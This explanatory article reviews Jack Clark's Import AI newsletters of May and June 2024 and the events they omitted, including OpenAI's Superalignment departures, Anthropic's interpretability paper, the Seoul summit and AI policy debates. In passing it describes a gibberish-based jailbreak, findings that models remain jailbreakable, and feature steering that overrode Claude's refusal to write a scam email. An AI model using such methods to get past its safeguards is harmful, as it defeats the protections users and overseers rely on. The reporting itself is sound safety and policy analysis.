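# Import AI in May and June 2024: OpenAI's safety departures and Situational Awareness

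## What Import AI printed in May and June 2024

Import AI is a newsletter about artificial intelligence research, written and published most weeks by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. In May and June 2024 he published seven issues, numbers 371 to 377. They contained research summaries, very short stories and one long essay, published on 3 June, in which he argued that people in AI policy, himself included, had been too confident. During those two months, the two leaders of OpenAI's team for controlling AI smarter than people resigned, and governments and companies met in Seoul to discuss AI safety. Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a paper on the inner workings of one of its models, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, released a book-length forecast called *Situational Awareness*. Clark covered none of these events beyond a passing mention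 of the Seoul meeting.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Scaling laws are measured patterns in how a model's performance improves with more computation, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). People who expect AGI soon base much of their argument on these laws.

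### Clark and the newsletter

Clark came to AI through journalism. On the newsletter's page, he describes himself as once the world's only distributed-systems reporter, at The Register, and then its only neural-network reporter, at Bloomberg. His Bloomberg editor tried to talk him out of joining OpenAI. According to Barr (2025), in *An Employee Told Me He Was Quitting to Join OpenAI in 2016*, the company was then less than a year old and had no visible source of funding apart from Elon Musk. Clark joined anyway, worked on strategy and communications, and became policy director. He left in 2020 and some months later was one of Anthropic's seven co-founders.

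The OECD put Import AI's readership at more than 25,000 in 2022. A later biography on Clark's website, which lists him as head of policy at Anthropic, gives 70,000 readers a week. *Commissioner — Jack Clark*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, now gives more than 100,000.

An issue usually has four to seven items. Each summarises a paper, a dataset or occasionally an essay, quotes from it, and ends with a comment labelled "Why this matters". The issue closes with a piece of fiction called "Tech Tales" and a note on what inspired it. Clark has long emphasised papers. When Barr asked how to find better AI stories, Clark used to tell him to "just read the research papers".

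### The May issues

Clark opened *Import AI 371*, published on 6 May, with an interview with Brian Chau, a founder of the advocacy group Alliance for the Future, who thinks many policies inspired by AI safety will do more harm than good. Clark took no side and recommended the interview as an example of informed people interpreting the same technical facts differently. He gave more space to SOPHON, a method from Zhejiang University and Ant Group for making an openly released model hard to retrain for a forbidden purpose. During training, developers simulate an attacker's attempts to fine-tune the model (train it further on new data) and adjust it so that those attempts work poorly, while still training it on its ordinary task. The method worked on small image models. Clark doubted that it would work on a model trained on trillions of data points, and pointed out that developers must know in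 advance which misuse they want to block. He also noted that Chinese firms under state censorship and Facebook, which was giving away its Llama models, had reason to want the same tool.

The same issue covered a dataset of 5.1 million street photographs for training systems to tell where a picture was taken. It also covered Med-Gemini, Google's medical model, which scored 91.1% on a benchmark of US medical licensing questions. Clark remarked that ten years earlier, some people might have called such a system a clear sign of general intelligence.

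A week later, on 13 May, *Import AI 372* (Clark, 2024) led with DeepSeek-V2, a language model that the Chinese start-up DeepSeek had released for anyone to download. The model is a mixture of experts, meaning that much of the network consists of many small sub-networks, and a routing step sends each token (a word or part of a word) to only a few of them. It therefore uses only 21 billion of its 236 billion parameters, about 9%, on any one token, so it needs little computation for its size. DeepSeek also reduced the memory the model needs to process text. A language model normally stores two sets of numbers, the "keys" and "values", for every token it has processed, and with long texts this store becomes a bottleneck. DeepSeek compressed the keys and values together into a single shorter vector. Its engineers also wrote their own low-level code for the Nvidia H800, a chip that Nvidia had weakened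 for the Chinese market to comply with American export controls.

Clark concluded that China had many teams capable of real invention despite export controls, and that "Made in China" would come to apply to AI models as it does to electric cars and drones. Some of the benchmark evidence was thin. On a mathematics test, DeepSeek-V2 beat Facebook's largest Llama 3 model by only 43.6% to 42.2%. The engineering was better evidence, since a team that can redesign attention and write its own chip code is likely to improve again. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes another weekly newsletter on AI, was less impressed. That month he compared two of the model's answers with those of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Mowshowitz (2024), in *AI #65*, gave the first a generous C, marked the second incomplete and asked whether this was really the competitor to worry about. Clark's assessment has held up better. In January 2025 DeepSeek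 released R1, a reasoning model close to OpenAI's best public one in mathematics and coding, and Clark (2025), in *Import AI 397*, ran the headline "DeepSeek means AI proliferation is guaranteed". He was claiming more than he had in May 2024, when he wrote about what Chinese teams could build and not about whether anyone could contain its spread.

Clark made a less well-supported claim in another item in issue 372. Chinese researchers had published a jailbreak (a way of wording requests so that a model ignores its safety training) that hid a harmful request in gibberish. Clark tried all the paper's prompts on Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, and none worked. He took this as support for the view that larger and smarter models are better at resisting such attacks, though he limited the claim to this type of jailbreak. That limit mattered because on 24 May Transformer, a weekly briefing on AI, reported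 that the UK's AI Safety Institute had found that every model it tested remained highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks.

### Guaranteed safety, and lessons from nuclear weapons

Issue 373, of 20 May, came closest to the technical problem on which OpenAI's departing researchers had worked: how anyone could be sure that a powerful system is safe. Clark (2024), in *Import AI 373*, described a proposal for "guaranteed safe" AI from researchers at Oxford, Berkeley, MIT, the British research agency ARIA and elsewhere. Ordinary testing tries a system on examples, and so can only establish that no failure has turned up yet. The proposal calls for a quantitative guarantee, which needs three components:

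- a safety specification, which states precisely which outcomes are unacceptable;
- a world model, which predicts the real-world consequences of anything the AI puts out;
- a verifier, which checks that the system satisfies the specification, so far as the world model can predict.

For a company that makes DNA to order, the specification would require rejecting any sequence that could help produce a pathogen. The world model would relate molecular structure to disease, and the verifier would use both to check each order before the company made anything.

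Clark thought the scheme could work in the abstract but objected that it depends on defining the system's use narrowly. Frontier developers were building systems for every use at once, and each new ability or kind of input multiplies the cases a guarantee must cover. His example was a hammer, which nobody could certify as safe without first specifying what its owner will do with it. A general-purpose model would therefore need a separate safety system for each setting where it is deployed. He saw one political merit in the proposal, which is that outsiders can audit and argue over a written specification. The DNA example suggests a second difficulty, which Clark did not press. The guarantee is only as good as the world model, and biologists have no complete theory of which molecules cause disease, so even a narrow use can be impossible to guarantee.

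The rest of issue 373 was about measurement. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of a standard multiple-choice test, offers ten answers instead of four, so pure guessing scores 10% rather than 25%. Claude 3 Sonnet scored about 82% on the old test and 58% on the new one. Clark also reported on a University of Toronto survey, with 23,882 responses from 21 countries, that found more optimism about AI in China and India than in Europe and the English-speaking countries. He inferred that Western governments have less of a mandate to regulate AI, but that does not clearly follow, because a public that distrusts AI may well want more rules for it.

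On 27 May, in *Import AI 374*, Clark covered a paper on how rival states share safety technology by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. Ding studied four American attempts to share ways of keeping nuclear weapons secure. The attempts with the Soviet Union and later Russia succeeded, while those with China and Pakistan mostly failed. Much of the paper concerns permissive action links, the coded locks that stop anyone from setting off a weapon without authority. Simple locks are nearly separate from the warhead, while complex ones are built deep into it. Ding compared the simple kind to a seatbelt, which one country can share with another as a general idea. He compared the complex kind to automatic emergency braking, which requires long discussions between engineers that may reveal how a country's own weapons work.

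Success also carries a risk, because a state that expects help with controlling its bombs may be more willing to build them or to keep them in a riskier state of alert. Clark's three lessons for AI were to let scientists from rival countries get to know each other long before anyone needs them to, to prefer safety ideas that can be explained without explaining a capability, and to act quickly when politics allows, since nobody knows how long that will last. The first lesson draws on the fact that many of the Russians and Americans who cooperated in the 1990s had met through a joint experiment in 1988, when each side's weapons scientists visited the other's laboratories to test ways of verifying a test-ban treaty. With only four cases, and with trust between the countries varying along with the technology, it is hard to tell which of the two decided the outcome.

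Issue 374 also reported that Berkeley researchers had found a Chinese dataset of 608 images of American and allied warships with boxes drawn around their radars. Clark commented that readers should expect people to use AI for everything. In the same issue, he covered MIT researchers who had compared 78 vision models and found that the more capable ones represent images in more similar ways. He read this as evidence that larger models represent the world more accurately.

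### The June issues

The special edition of 3 June, issue 375, opened with the essay on GPT-2, the language model that OpenAI had released in steps in 2019 for fear of misuse. The programmer Simon Willison linked to the essay the same day in *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024). Clark followed it with a reply to the scholar Milton Mueller, who considers AGI a myth, and an item on training models across scattered computers. He also noted that CoreWeave, which rents out computers for AI, had borrowed $7.5 billion. Clark saw the loan as a sign of a maturing industry, since companies borrow on that scale when their income is predictable. He also discussed an essay by the philosopher Henry Shevlin, who expects the public to treat AI systems as conscious long before experts agree. Clark's intuition was that present models have no moral claims on us, but he did not know how long that would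 remain true.

*Import AI 376* (Clark, 2024), published on 10 June, was very short because Clark had spent the weekend looking after his child alone. It covered 1,068 hours of recorded meerkat calls, a method for writing very detailed image captions, an agent for a Naruto fighting game, and a benchmark in 16 African languages. On that benchmark, GPT-4o, the best model, averaged 48.1, and Llama 3 averaged 25.5. Clark suspected that models might do far worse in languages with little text online.

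On 17 June, in issue 377, Clark reported that Microsoft could clone a voice from a three-second recording. Microsoft had no plans to release the system, but he expected others to build one now that they knew it was possible. He congratulated the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, on stating plainly that it wants to shut down frontier AI development, and described a new prize for solving ARC, a set of visual puzzles that models at the time could not solve. His last item was about a test in which MIT researchers sent synthesis companies 25 disguised orders for dangerous genetic sequences, and 24 went through. The test showed that the existing screening, which the guaranteed-safe system in the DNA example of four weeks before would have to improve on, was easy to fool.

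### What the issues leave out

In the newsletter's website archive, none of the seven issues reports the departures from OpenAI, *Scaling Monosemanticity* or *Situational Awareness*. Seoul appears once, in a list of Clark's own policy work in the essay of 3 June. Clark had time to mention most of these events. Fortune (2024) reported on 15 May, five days before issue 373, that Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the OpenAI team, were leaving. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) dates the release of Aschenbrenner's manuscript to 4 June, and two more issues appeared that month. Only Anthropic's new model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, came too late for the June issues, three days after issue 377. The next issue, *Import AI 378*, appeared on 6 July and mentions neither the model nor the earlier events. The Substack edition of that issue, which is where the newsletter appears first,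 has the same items.

A few passages relate indirectly to these events. In issue 372, while discussing an essay by the philosopher Nick Land, Clark wondered how much control people have over a technology that "wants to work", a phrase he credited to Sutskever. Sutskever's departure became public the next day. Issue 374, published a few days after the Seoul summit, ends with a poem in which officials preparing for an alien invasion convene working groups and agree on principles. Clark writes in a note that the aliens stand for AGI, and that AI policy often feels like building infrastructure for something unknown that people expect to arrive. Neither the poem and its note nor the issue's item on Ding mentions the summit, although governments in Seoul had just announced a network of safety institutes that might share information about models, a subject very close to Ding's.

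Other newsletters treated the events of the same two weeks as urgent. Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) published *OpenAI: Exodus*, a long post on the resignations, on 20 May, the same day as issue 373 of Import AI. Later that week, in *AI #65*, he called these the busiest two weeks so far and listed eight subjects he had to put off, including the Seoul summit and Anthropic's paper. The Transformer issue of 24 May opened with the summit and then OpenAI. It put Anthropic's paper near the end, followed by a few lines on what appears to be the Toronto survey, to which Clark had devoted a full item.

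Clark gave no reason for the omissions in any of the seven issues. His newsletter is chiefly about research papers, and he was a senior officer of a company that competes with OpenAI. These facts may explain some of the omissions, but neither explains all of them. In these weeks he included a loan, a prize and MIRI's strategy document, none of them a research paper, yet he left out *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a research paper from his own company.

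## The events of those weeks: OpenAI's departures, Anthropic's releases and the Seoul summit

The first event Clark left out was the end of the OpenAI team that Sutskever and Leike led. The company had set up the team, called Superalignment, in July 2023 to work on controlling superintelligence (AI far more capable than people in nearly every field). Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, was then the company's chief scientist, and Leike was its head of alignment (the work of making AI do what people intend).

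### What OpenAI had promised

At the time, developers trained models to behave well largely by having people rate their answers. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike and Sutskever argued that this would stop working, because people cannot reliably supervise a system much smarter than themselves. They gave themselves four years to find something better. They planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, then use a great deal of computing power to run that research at scale.

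To train the first such system, they would use AI to help people judge work too difficult to judge unaided, and study how models apply what they learn from tasks people can check to tasks people cannot. They would then search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of it inside the model. Finally, they would deliberately train misaligned models to test whether their methods caught them.

The team's best-known result, from December 2023, concerned the second of these problems. Researchers can't yet study people supervising a model smarter than they are, so the team had a weak model supervise a strong one. They trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2, including its mistakes. On language tasks, GPT-4 did much better than the weaker model, though not as well as when it was trained on correct answers.

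OpenAI backed the plan with "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". This wording tied the amount to what OpenAI had in July 2023, so the promised share of the company's total would shrink as it bought more chips. OpenAI also set no schedule, and it promised the compute for work on the problem, not strictly for the team. It called the team its "chief basic research bet" but expected other teams to contribute.

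### The resignations

On 14 May 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced that Sutskever was leaving and that Jakub Pachocki, who had led the development of GPT-4, would replace him as chief scientist. Sutskever's position had been weak since November 2023, when he voted as a board member to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then publicly regretted it when the staff rebelled. According to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), Sutskever never came back to work after Altman's return and had no further part in directing the team.

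Leike resigned at almost the same time and explained why in a series of posts on 17 May, which the LessWrong chronology *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI* quotes at length. He wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities and wanted it to put far more effort into preparing for the next generations of models, including their security, monitoring and alignment. His team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, he said, and over the years safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He ended by telling OpenAI's employees that he was counting on them to change the culture (Goldman, 2024).

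Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied the next day. According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), they agreed that safety work had to keep up with each new model and said they were willing to delay releases of models that had not reached their safety bar. *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims* reproduces a passage in which they pointed to their work on GPT-4 and to the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's procedure for testing models for dangerous abilities. They emphasized testing models under development, whereas Leike's team had worked mainly on methods for future models, and they did not answer his complaint about computing power.

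OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other research groups. There is a reasonable case for this, since safety researchers may have more influence on a model when they work beside the people training it than when they work in a separate group. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took that possibility seriously but thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. Axios had thought the departures were at least as likely to be the last of the dissent as a sign of a wider split. By late August, Fortune (2024) listed eight further departures, including Collin Burns, the lead author of the December paper, and John Schulman, the co-founder who had taken over the alignment work in May.

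### Whether OpenAI kept the promise

Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra capacity in between. The company's leaders routinely turned down the team's requests. Five said the problem grew worse after the attempt to remove Altman, while one said it had existed from the beginning. All six spoke anonymously, but Leike had said much the same in public. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

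Nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. One source said it could have meant 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth. In April 2026 Tech Brew summarised a New Yorker investigation that put the team's actual share at around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. If both sets of figures use the same base, OpenAI was behind an even schedule and could claim to be on track only if most of the total was due in the fourth year. It closed the team after ten months, well before then.

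OpenAI could still claim to be keeping the promise through other groups. In August 2024 Altman described it as a commitment to give at least 20% of computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company. This differs from the July 2023 promise because "safety efforts" can include work on the products OpenAI already sells, work that the original announcement explicitly treated as separate.

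### The exit agreements and the right to warn

Leike's criticism was unusual partly because few people who left OpenAI said anything in public. On 17 May the journalist Kelsey Piper reported one reason in Vox. In a passage that Willison quoted, she described an exit agreement that forbade former employees from criticising the company for life, or from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it, or broke it, could lose all their vested equity (shares they had already earned), which was likely worth millions of dollars.

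Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Even if both statements were true, the threat would still have worked, because a person deciding whether to speak could not know that the company would not carry it out. Vox soon obtained company documents that cast doubt on the second statement. Gizmodo reported that Altman and other senior executives had signed them. According to Transformer, Altman had signed a document giving OpenAI the power to claw back equity, and three other executives had signed the termination papers that relied on it. Altman was responsible for the clause because he signed the document, even if he had not read it.

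On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), the company also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former staff from it, unless OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, apologised. For a time it was unclear whether critics could take part in the occasional events where former staff could sell their shares.

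The change did not affect ordinary confidentiality agreements, and on 4 June thirteen people asked for more. Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI, and two came from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, they argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems that they have little duty to share, and that laws protecting whistleblowers are of limited use because they concentrate on illegal acts. Much of what worried the signatories was legal. They asked companies to:

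- make no agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not retaliate against critics financially;
- set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- let employees discuss risks in public, so long as they protect trade secrets;
- not punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The last request went furthest. The signatories wanted employees to be free to raise concerns publicly until an adequate anonymous channel existed, but accepted that employees should use such a channel first once it did. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known researchers in AI, endorsed the letter. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* objected that the signatories accused companies of recklessness but gave few details. The signatories cited confidentiality,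 which is a fair explanation, but readers still could not judge how serious the undisclosed problems were.

On 28 May, as *The Breaking Point* (2025) recounts, Leike announced that he was joining Anthropic to lead a team on supervising stronger systems, learning from weak supervision and automating alignment research. The team's agenda was essentially that of OpenAI's Superalignment programme. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence on 19 June with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They said the company would have one product, a safe superintelligence, and would sell nothing before that, so that commercial pressure could not distract it.

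### Looking inside Claude 3 Sonnet

On 21 May Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, by Adly Templeton and colleagues. The paper is about how to find out what is happening inside a model without relying on its answers, a problem the Superalignment plan had also included. Studying single neurons works poorly because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A model appears to store many more concepts than it has neurons by representing each concept as a direction, a particular pattern of activity across many neurons. Researchers call a direction a feature when it corresponds to something a person can recognise.

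To find these directions, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that splits a model's activity into many features, few of them active at once. They ran text through Claude 3 Sonnet, the middle-sized model of its family, and recorded the list of numbers that represents each token at a point halfway through the network. The autoencoder's first layer turned each list, x, into millions of feature strengths, setting any negative value to zero. Its second layer multiplied each strength, fᵢ, by that feature's direction, dᵢ, and added up the results to rebuild the original:

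x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here b is a constant that the network also learns. Training reduced the squared error of the rebuilt list plus a penalty on the total strength of the features. The penalty favors describing each token with a few features that fit it well. Without it, the autoencoder could use thousands of features at once, and none would need to mean anything in particular. To work out what a feature represented, the researchers then read the passages on which it was most active.

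They trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and those features together explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity. In the largest autoencoder, about 65% of the features were never active on a sample of 10 million tokens, which left roughly 12 million that were.

One feature was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Russian and other languages, and on photographs of it, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. To test whether the feature affected the model's behavior, they set it to ten times its highest normal value in the autoencoder's reconstruction of the model's activity, added back what the reconstruction had missed, and ran the remaining layers. Claude normally said it had no physical form when asked,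 but with this change it said it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic let the public talk to this version for a day.

The bridge experiment was good evidence that the feature had a causal role, which a list of matching passages alone could not show. The same technique worked on features more relevant to safety. Strengthening one that responded to scam emails made the model write a scam email, which it would otherwise refuse to do. Templeton and colleagues also found features for deception, flattery and flaws in computer code. They warned that a feature for deception does not mean that a model is deceiving anyone; a model needs some representation of lying just to understand a novel.

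They were equally direct about how much they had missed. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, yet they found features for only about 60% of the boroughs. They estimated that finding all the model's features with the same method would take far more computing power than training the model had. They had also examined only one point in the network, and some features may be spread over several layers.

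Later researchers have been less enthusiastic about sparse autoencoders as a practical tool. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave them lower priority, reporting that a much simpler classifier, trained directly on a model's activity, was better at detecting harmful requests. Anthropic kept using sparse autoencoders and related networks to trace how a model reaches an answer and to examine Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025.

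### The Seoul summit

South Korea and Britain hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May, six months after the first such summit at Bletchley Park in England. Its most concrete result was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese company Zhipu. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. In it, the company had to define the point at which a model's risks would become intolerable and explain how it would test for them and what safeguards it would apply. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below its own thresholds.

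Anthropic already had a policy of this kind. According to the summary Mowshowitz quoted in *AI #65*, the company committed to naming dangerous capabilities in advance, testing for them, and pausing training or deployment if its safeguards were not strong enough. Mowshowitz liked most of it but doubted the planned safeguards, which would layer kinds of protection that users could already get around. The Seoul text was also weak because it let each company choose its own thresholds and set no penalty for missing them.

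Governments agreed on less. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union committed to working on severe risks, including models that could evade human oversight or help people make chemical or biological weapons. China took part in the discussions but did not sign. The new network of safety institutes, whose members included the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and the EU, first met in San Francisco that November.

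Most signatories have published safety frameworks, but the commitment not to build a model if its risks were too high has proved much less firm. In March 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks, ten of them from the original 16. Elon Musk's xAI had published only a draft and then missed its own deadline for a final version. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing details of its safety testing. Google said it was meeting the commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, arguing that stopping while competitors carried on would not make anyone safer.

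### Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 June. It cost a fifth as much to use as Claude 3 Opus, until then the company's best model, and ran twice as fast. Anthropic published these scores, in per cent:

| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 59.4 | 50.4 | 53.6 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 88.3 | 85.7 | 88.7 |
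| HumanEval (short programming tasks) | 92.0 | 84.9 | 90.2 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 71.1 | 60.1 | 76.6 |

The model was clearly better than Opus, and ahead of GPT-4o in science and programming but behind it in mathematics. In an internal test of fixing or extending existing software, it solved 64% of the problems and Opus solved 38%. Before the release, Anthropic gave the model to the UK's AI Safety Institute, which tested it and shared the results with its American counterpart. The governments at the Seoul summit wanted to encourage this kind of outside testing, but Anthropic's announcement did not say what the institute had found.

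The release revived an argument about whether Anthropic had promised not to push the frontier of AI capabilities. In March, Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, had written that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave him the impression that the company would not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch. The writer Gwern Branwen similarly remembered a 2022 conversation with Amodei, from which he understood that Anthropic would build the strongest models for its research but release only the second-best.

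However, nobody has produced a public promise in those terms. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, from March 2023, Anthropic wrote that it did not wish to speed up progress in capabilities, but also that serious safety research required working with frontier models. Its formal policy made releases depend on a model's dangers and the safeguards against them, and did not mention whether competitors had anything better. On this evidence, Anthropic did not break a written commitment. But two people who spoke separately with Amodei came away with the same belief, and the lack of a written promise would not settle the matter for investors or employees who chose Anthropic partly because of that belief.

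## Clark's case for restraint in AI policy, and the replies

Clark had faced the question of holding back a strong model long before Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He was at OpenAI in 2019 when the company released GPT-2 in stages. The 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote unusually coherent text and set records on seven of the eight tasks OpenAI tried, without being tuned for them. OpenAI had also built smaller versions, starting at about 120 million parameters, and could see performance improve with size, so its staff worried about GPT-2's successors as well as GPT-2. On 3 June 2024, Clark looked back at the staged release in "GPT2, Five Years On", an essay in *Import AI 375*, and asked what it should teach people in AI policy.

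### What OpenAI foresaw in 2019

OpenAI had warned that people might use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. Clark found that all of this had happened, but mostly with much better models released years later, and with less effect so far than OpenAI had feared. OpenAI had not listed what was probably the most disruptive use, filling the web with low-grade text to make money.

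He blamed the error partly on OpenAI's staff imagining what an evil version of OpenAI would do, when very few groups in the world had that much skill and money. Abuse became common only when simple websites such as ChatGPT let anyone use the technology. OpenAI had also done too few experiments. It had compared synthetic news articles with real ones, which helped people judge the risk of fake news, but it had no such evidence for its warning about impersonation.

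The partial release also annoyed people, who called it strange marketing, a break with academic openness, or the work of young people who did not understand the world. Several groups then built and published models of similar strength, including Salesforce's CTRL. Clark suspected there would have been fewer copies if OpenAI had simply released GPT-2, because fewer people would have wanted to prove the company wrong.

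This is the weakest part of his account. He gave no evidence of the copiers' motives. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI's announcement showed people that such a model was possible, which is the reason Clark himself gave two weeks later for expecting copies of Microsoft's voice-cloning system. If so, the announcement would have encouraged imitators whatever OpenAI did with the model.

### Why Clark wanted policy to do less

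Clark concluded that people who understand a technology can often predict what it will eventually do, but are poor at predicting when it will do so, on what scale and with how much harm. He thought that using such predictions to justify strict rules now was a serious problem. He also argued that "policy is a ratchet", because governments are reluctant to give up powers once they have them, so the powers a government receives today are the least it will have in future.

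Clark's guarantee that nobody could take powers back from governments was too strong, though one can reasonably expect it to be slow and difficult. Governments do sometimes give powers back. In the 1980s, for example, the United States stopped regulating air fares and abolished the agency responsible. Clark's one example was the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which appears to have discouraged the building of reactors. That example supports a different claim, that a regulator can slow an industry down.

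For these reasons he found himself increasingly at odds with several ideas then popular in AI policy:

- requiring a licence to develop AI systems;
- making it harder and more expensive to deploy large open models, which anyone can download;
- shutting down AI development worldwide for some period;
- creating new government bodies whose rules companies must satisfy before deployment;
- justifying oversight in the name of "safety" without measured risks or a well-developed account of how the harm would occur.

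Clark accepted that these ideas had merits, but he wanted people to treat the resulting powers as dangerous in themselves. He worried that anyone who thinks humanity's survival is at stake will accept almost any measure and overlook how unpopular it is. He believed such measures provoke opposition, as the staged release of GPT-2 had.

Clark preferred a few policies that would be useful however AI turned out. He was most confident that governments should measure what AI systems can do and how they affect society, which OpenAI had already recommended in its GPT-2 announcement. Many disputes in AI policy come from different assumptions about how fast particular abilities will improve, and measurement can settle some of them. But it can't settle what to do about a dangerous result. If a government had only measured AI before getting such a result, it would have to create powers to respond in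 a hurry, with less time to limit them.

Near the end, Clark conceded that significant regulation might be necessary if AI kept scaling as he and his colleagues expected. He doubted that anyone had properly considered how much liberty would be lost if they were right, or how much opportunity would be lost if they were wrong. His case for restraint would therefore weaken if the uncertainty about scaling went away.

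### How much the falling cost of GPT-2 proves

Clark also argued that controlling GPT-2 would have achieved little, because training it soon became so cheap. A public estimate put the original cost at about $50,000, and he calculated that the same training would cost $250 in 2024. To be conservative he doubled both figures, to $100,000 and $500:

$100,000 ÷ $500 = 200

200^(1/5) ≈ 2.9

The cost had fallen by a factor of 200 in five years, or about 2.9 a year, halving roughly every eight months. Doubling both figures did not make the result more conservative, because the ratio stayed the same. Willison put the 2024 cost at around $20, which is lower than the original $50,000 by a factor of 2,500, or about 4.8 a year. Clark concluded that nobody can control a technology that becomes more than a hundred times cheaper in five years.

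This argument is a good one when applied to a fixed level of ability. A government that had banned models like GPT-2 in 2019 would, by 2024, have had to watch everyone with a few hundred dollars. But developers at the frontier keep spending more to build stronger models. In the same issue, Clark put the price of entry at hundreds of millions of dollars, and a regulator can find the few companies able to pay that. Suppose a new model costs $100 million to train and its cost falls as fast as GPT-2's did. It would take a little over four years to reach $1 million and almost nine to reach $10,000. So rules for the frontier could delay the spread of a dangerous ability by several years, which is useful if people spend that time building defences.

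California's SB 1047, which legislators were then debating, took this approach. After amendments that week, it applied only to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train. As computing became cheaper, a model of any given size would eventually cost less than that to train and fall outside the bill.

Rules for frontier AI also depend on governments being able to find the computers that train it. Clark considered what would happen if they could not, in an item summarising the researcher Aksh Garg's overview of decentralised training, in which many scattered machines train one model over the internet. The cryptocurrency Ethereum had shown that millions of graphics chips could work on one problem, and by Garg's figures the owner of a high-end gaming card could make perhaps $17 a day from AI training, compared with $5 from cryptocurrency. However,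 the machines have to exchange results as they train, and the ordinary internet is too unreliable to do this well, a problem few people had worked on. Clark pointed out that most AI policy assumes there will be few frontier models, trained on large collections of computers that someone can track. Both assumptions would fail if decentralised training worked.

There was some progress over the next year. Clark (2025) reported in *Import AI 410* that the start-up Nous had raised $50 million, after training a model of about 15 billion parameters in this way the previous December. The model was ten times the size of GPT-2 but only about a sixteenth the size of DeepSeek-V2. In 2026 companies with very large data centres still train the leading models, and Anthropic assumed this in the law it proposed that June. According to Quartz (2026), the law would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵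 operations by developers that earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development. A loose network of volunteers would probably escape those rules, so the rules would be adequate only while no such network could train a dangerous model.

### The case for a worldwide halt

The safety organisation MIRI wanted a much stronger measure than any Clark supported. In its 2024 communications strategy, which Clark quoted in issue 377, it aimed to convince major powers to "shut down the development of frontier AI systems worldwide". MIRI believes that AI smarter than people will kill everyone if its goals are misaligned. It expected politicians to pass and enforce strong enough laws only if they understood this danger, so it planned to explain it to them directly rather than ask for milder measures.

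Someone who accepts MIRI's premise can use several of Clark's arguments to support acting early. If nobody can predict when a dangerous system will arrive, governments cannot safely wait until it is close. OpenAI expected harm too early in 2019, but forecasters can also expect it too late, and nobody could correct that mistake after an extinction. People could at least try to take back powers given to a government, though it might be hard. The falling cost of training is another reason to act early, because an ability is easier to stop before anyone has built it than to contain once it is cheap.

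The remaining dispute is about whether the premise is true and whether a halt could work. Clark attributed the fall in GPT-2's cost to better algorithms as well as better computers. People can improve algorithms without a huge data centre, so a lasting halt would probably have to restrict some research as well as large training runs. MIRI has since published a paper on the technical tools that slowing or stopping AI would require, and Clark opened *Import AI 421* (2025) with it. In a 2026 newsletter, MIRI also described a sample treaty and a comparison of four ways of governing AI, in which only a halt avoided an unacceptably large risk of catastrophe. The sample treaty shows what states would have to agree to, but it is little evidence that rivals would sign it.

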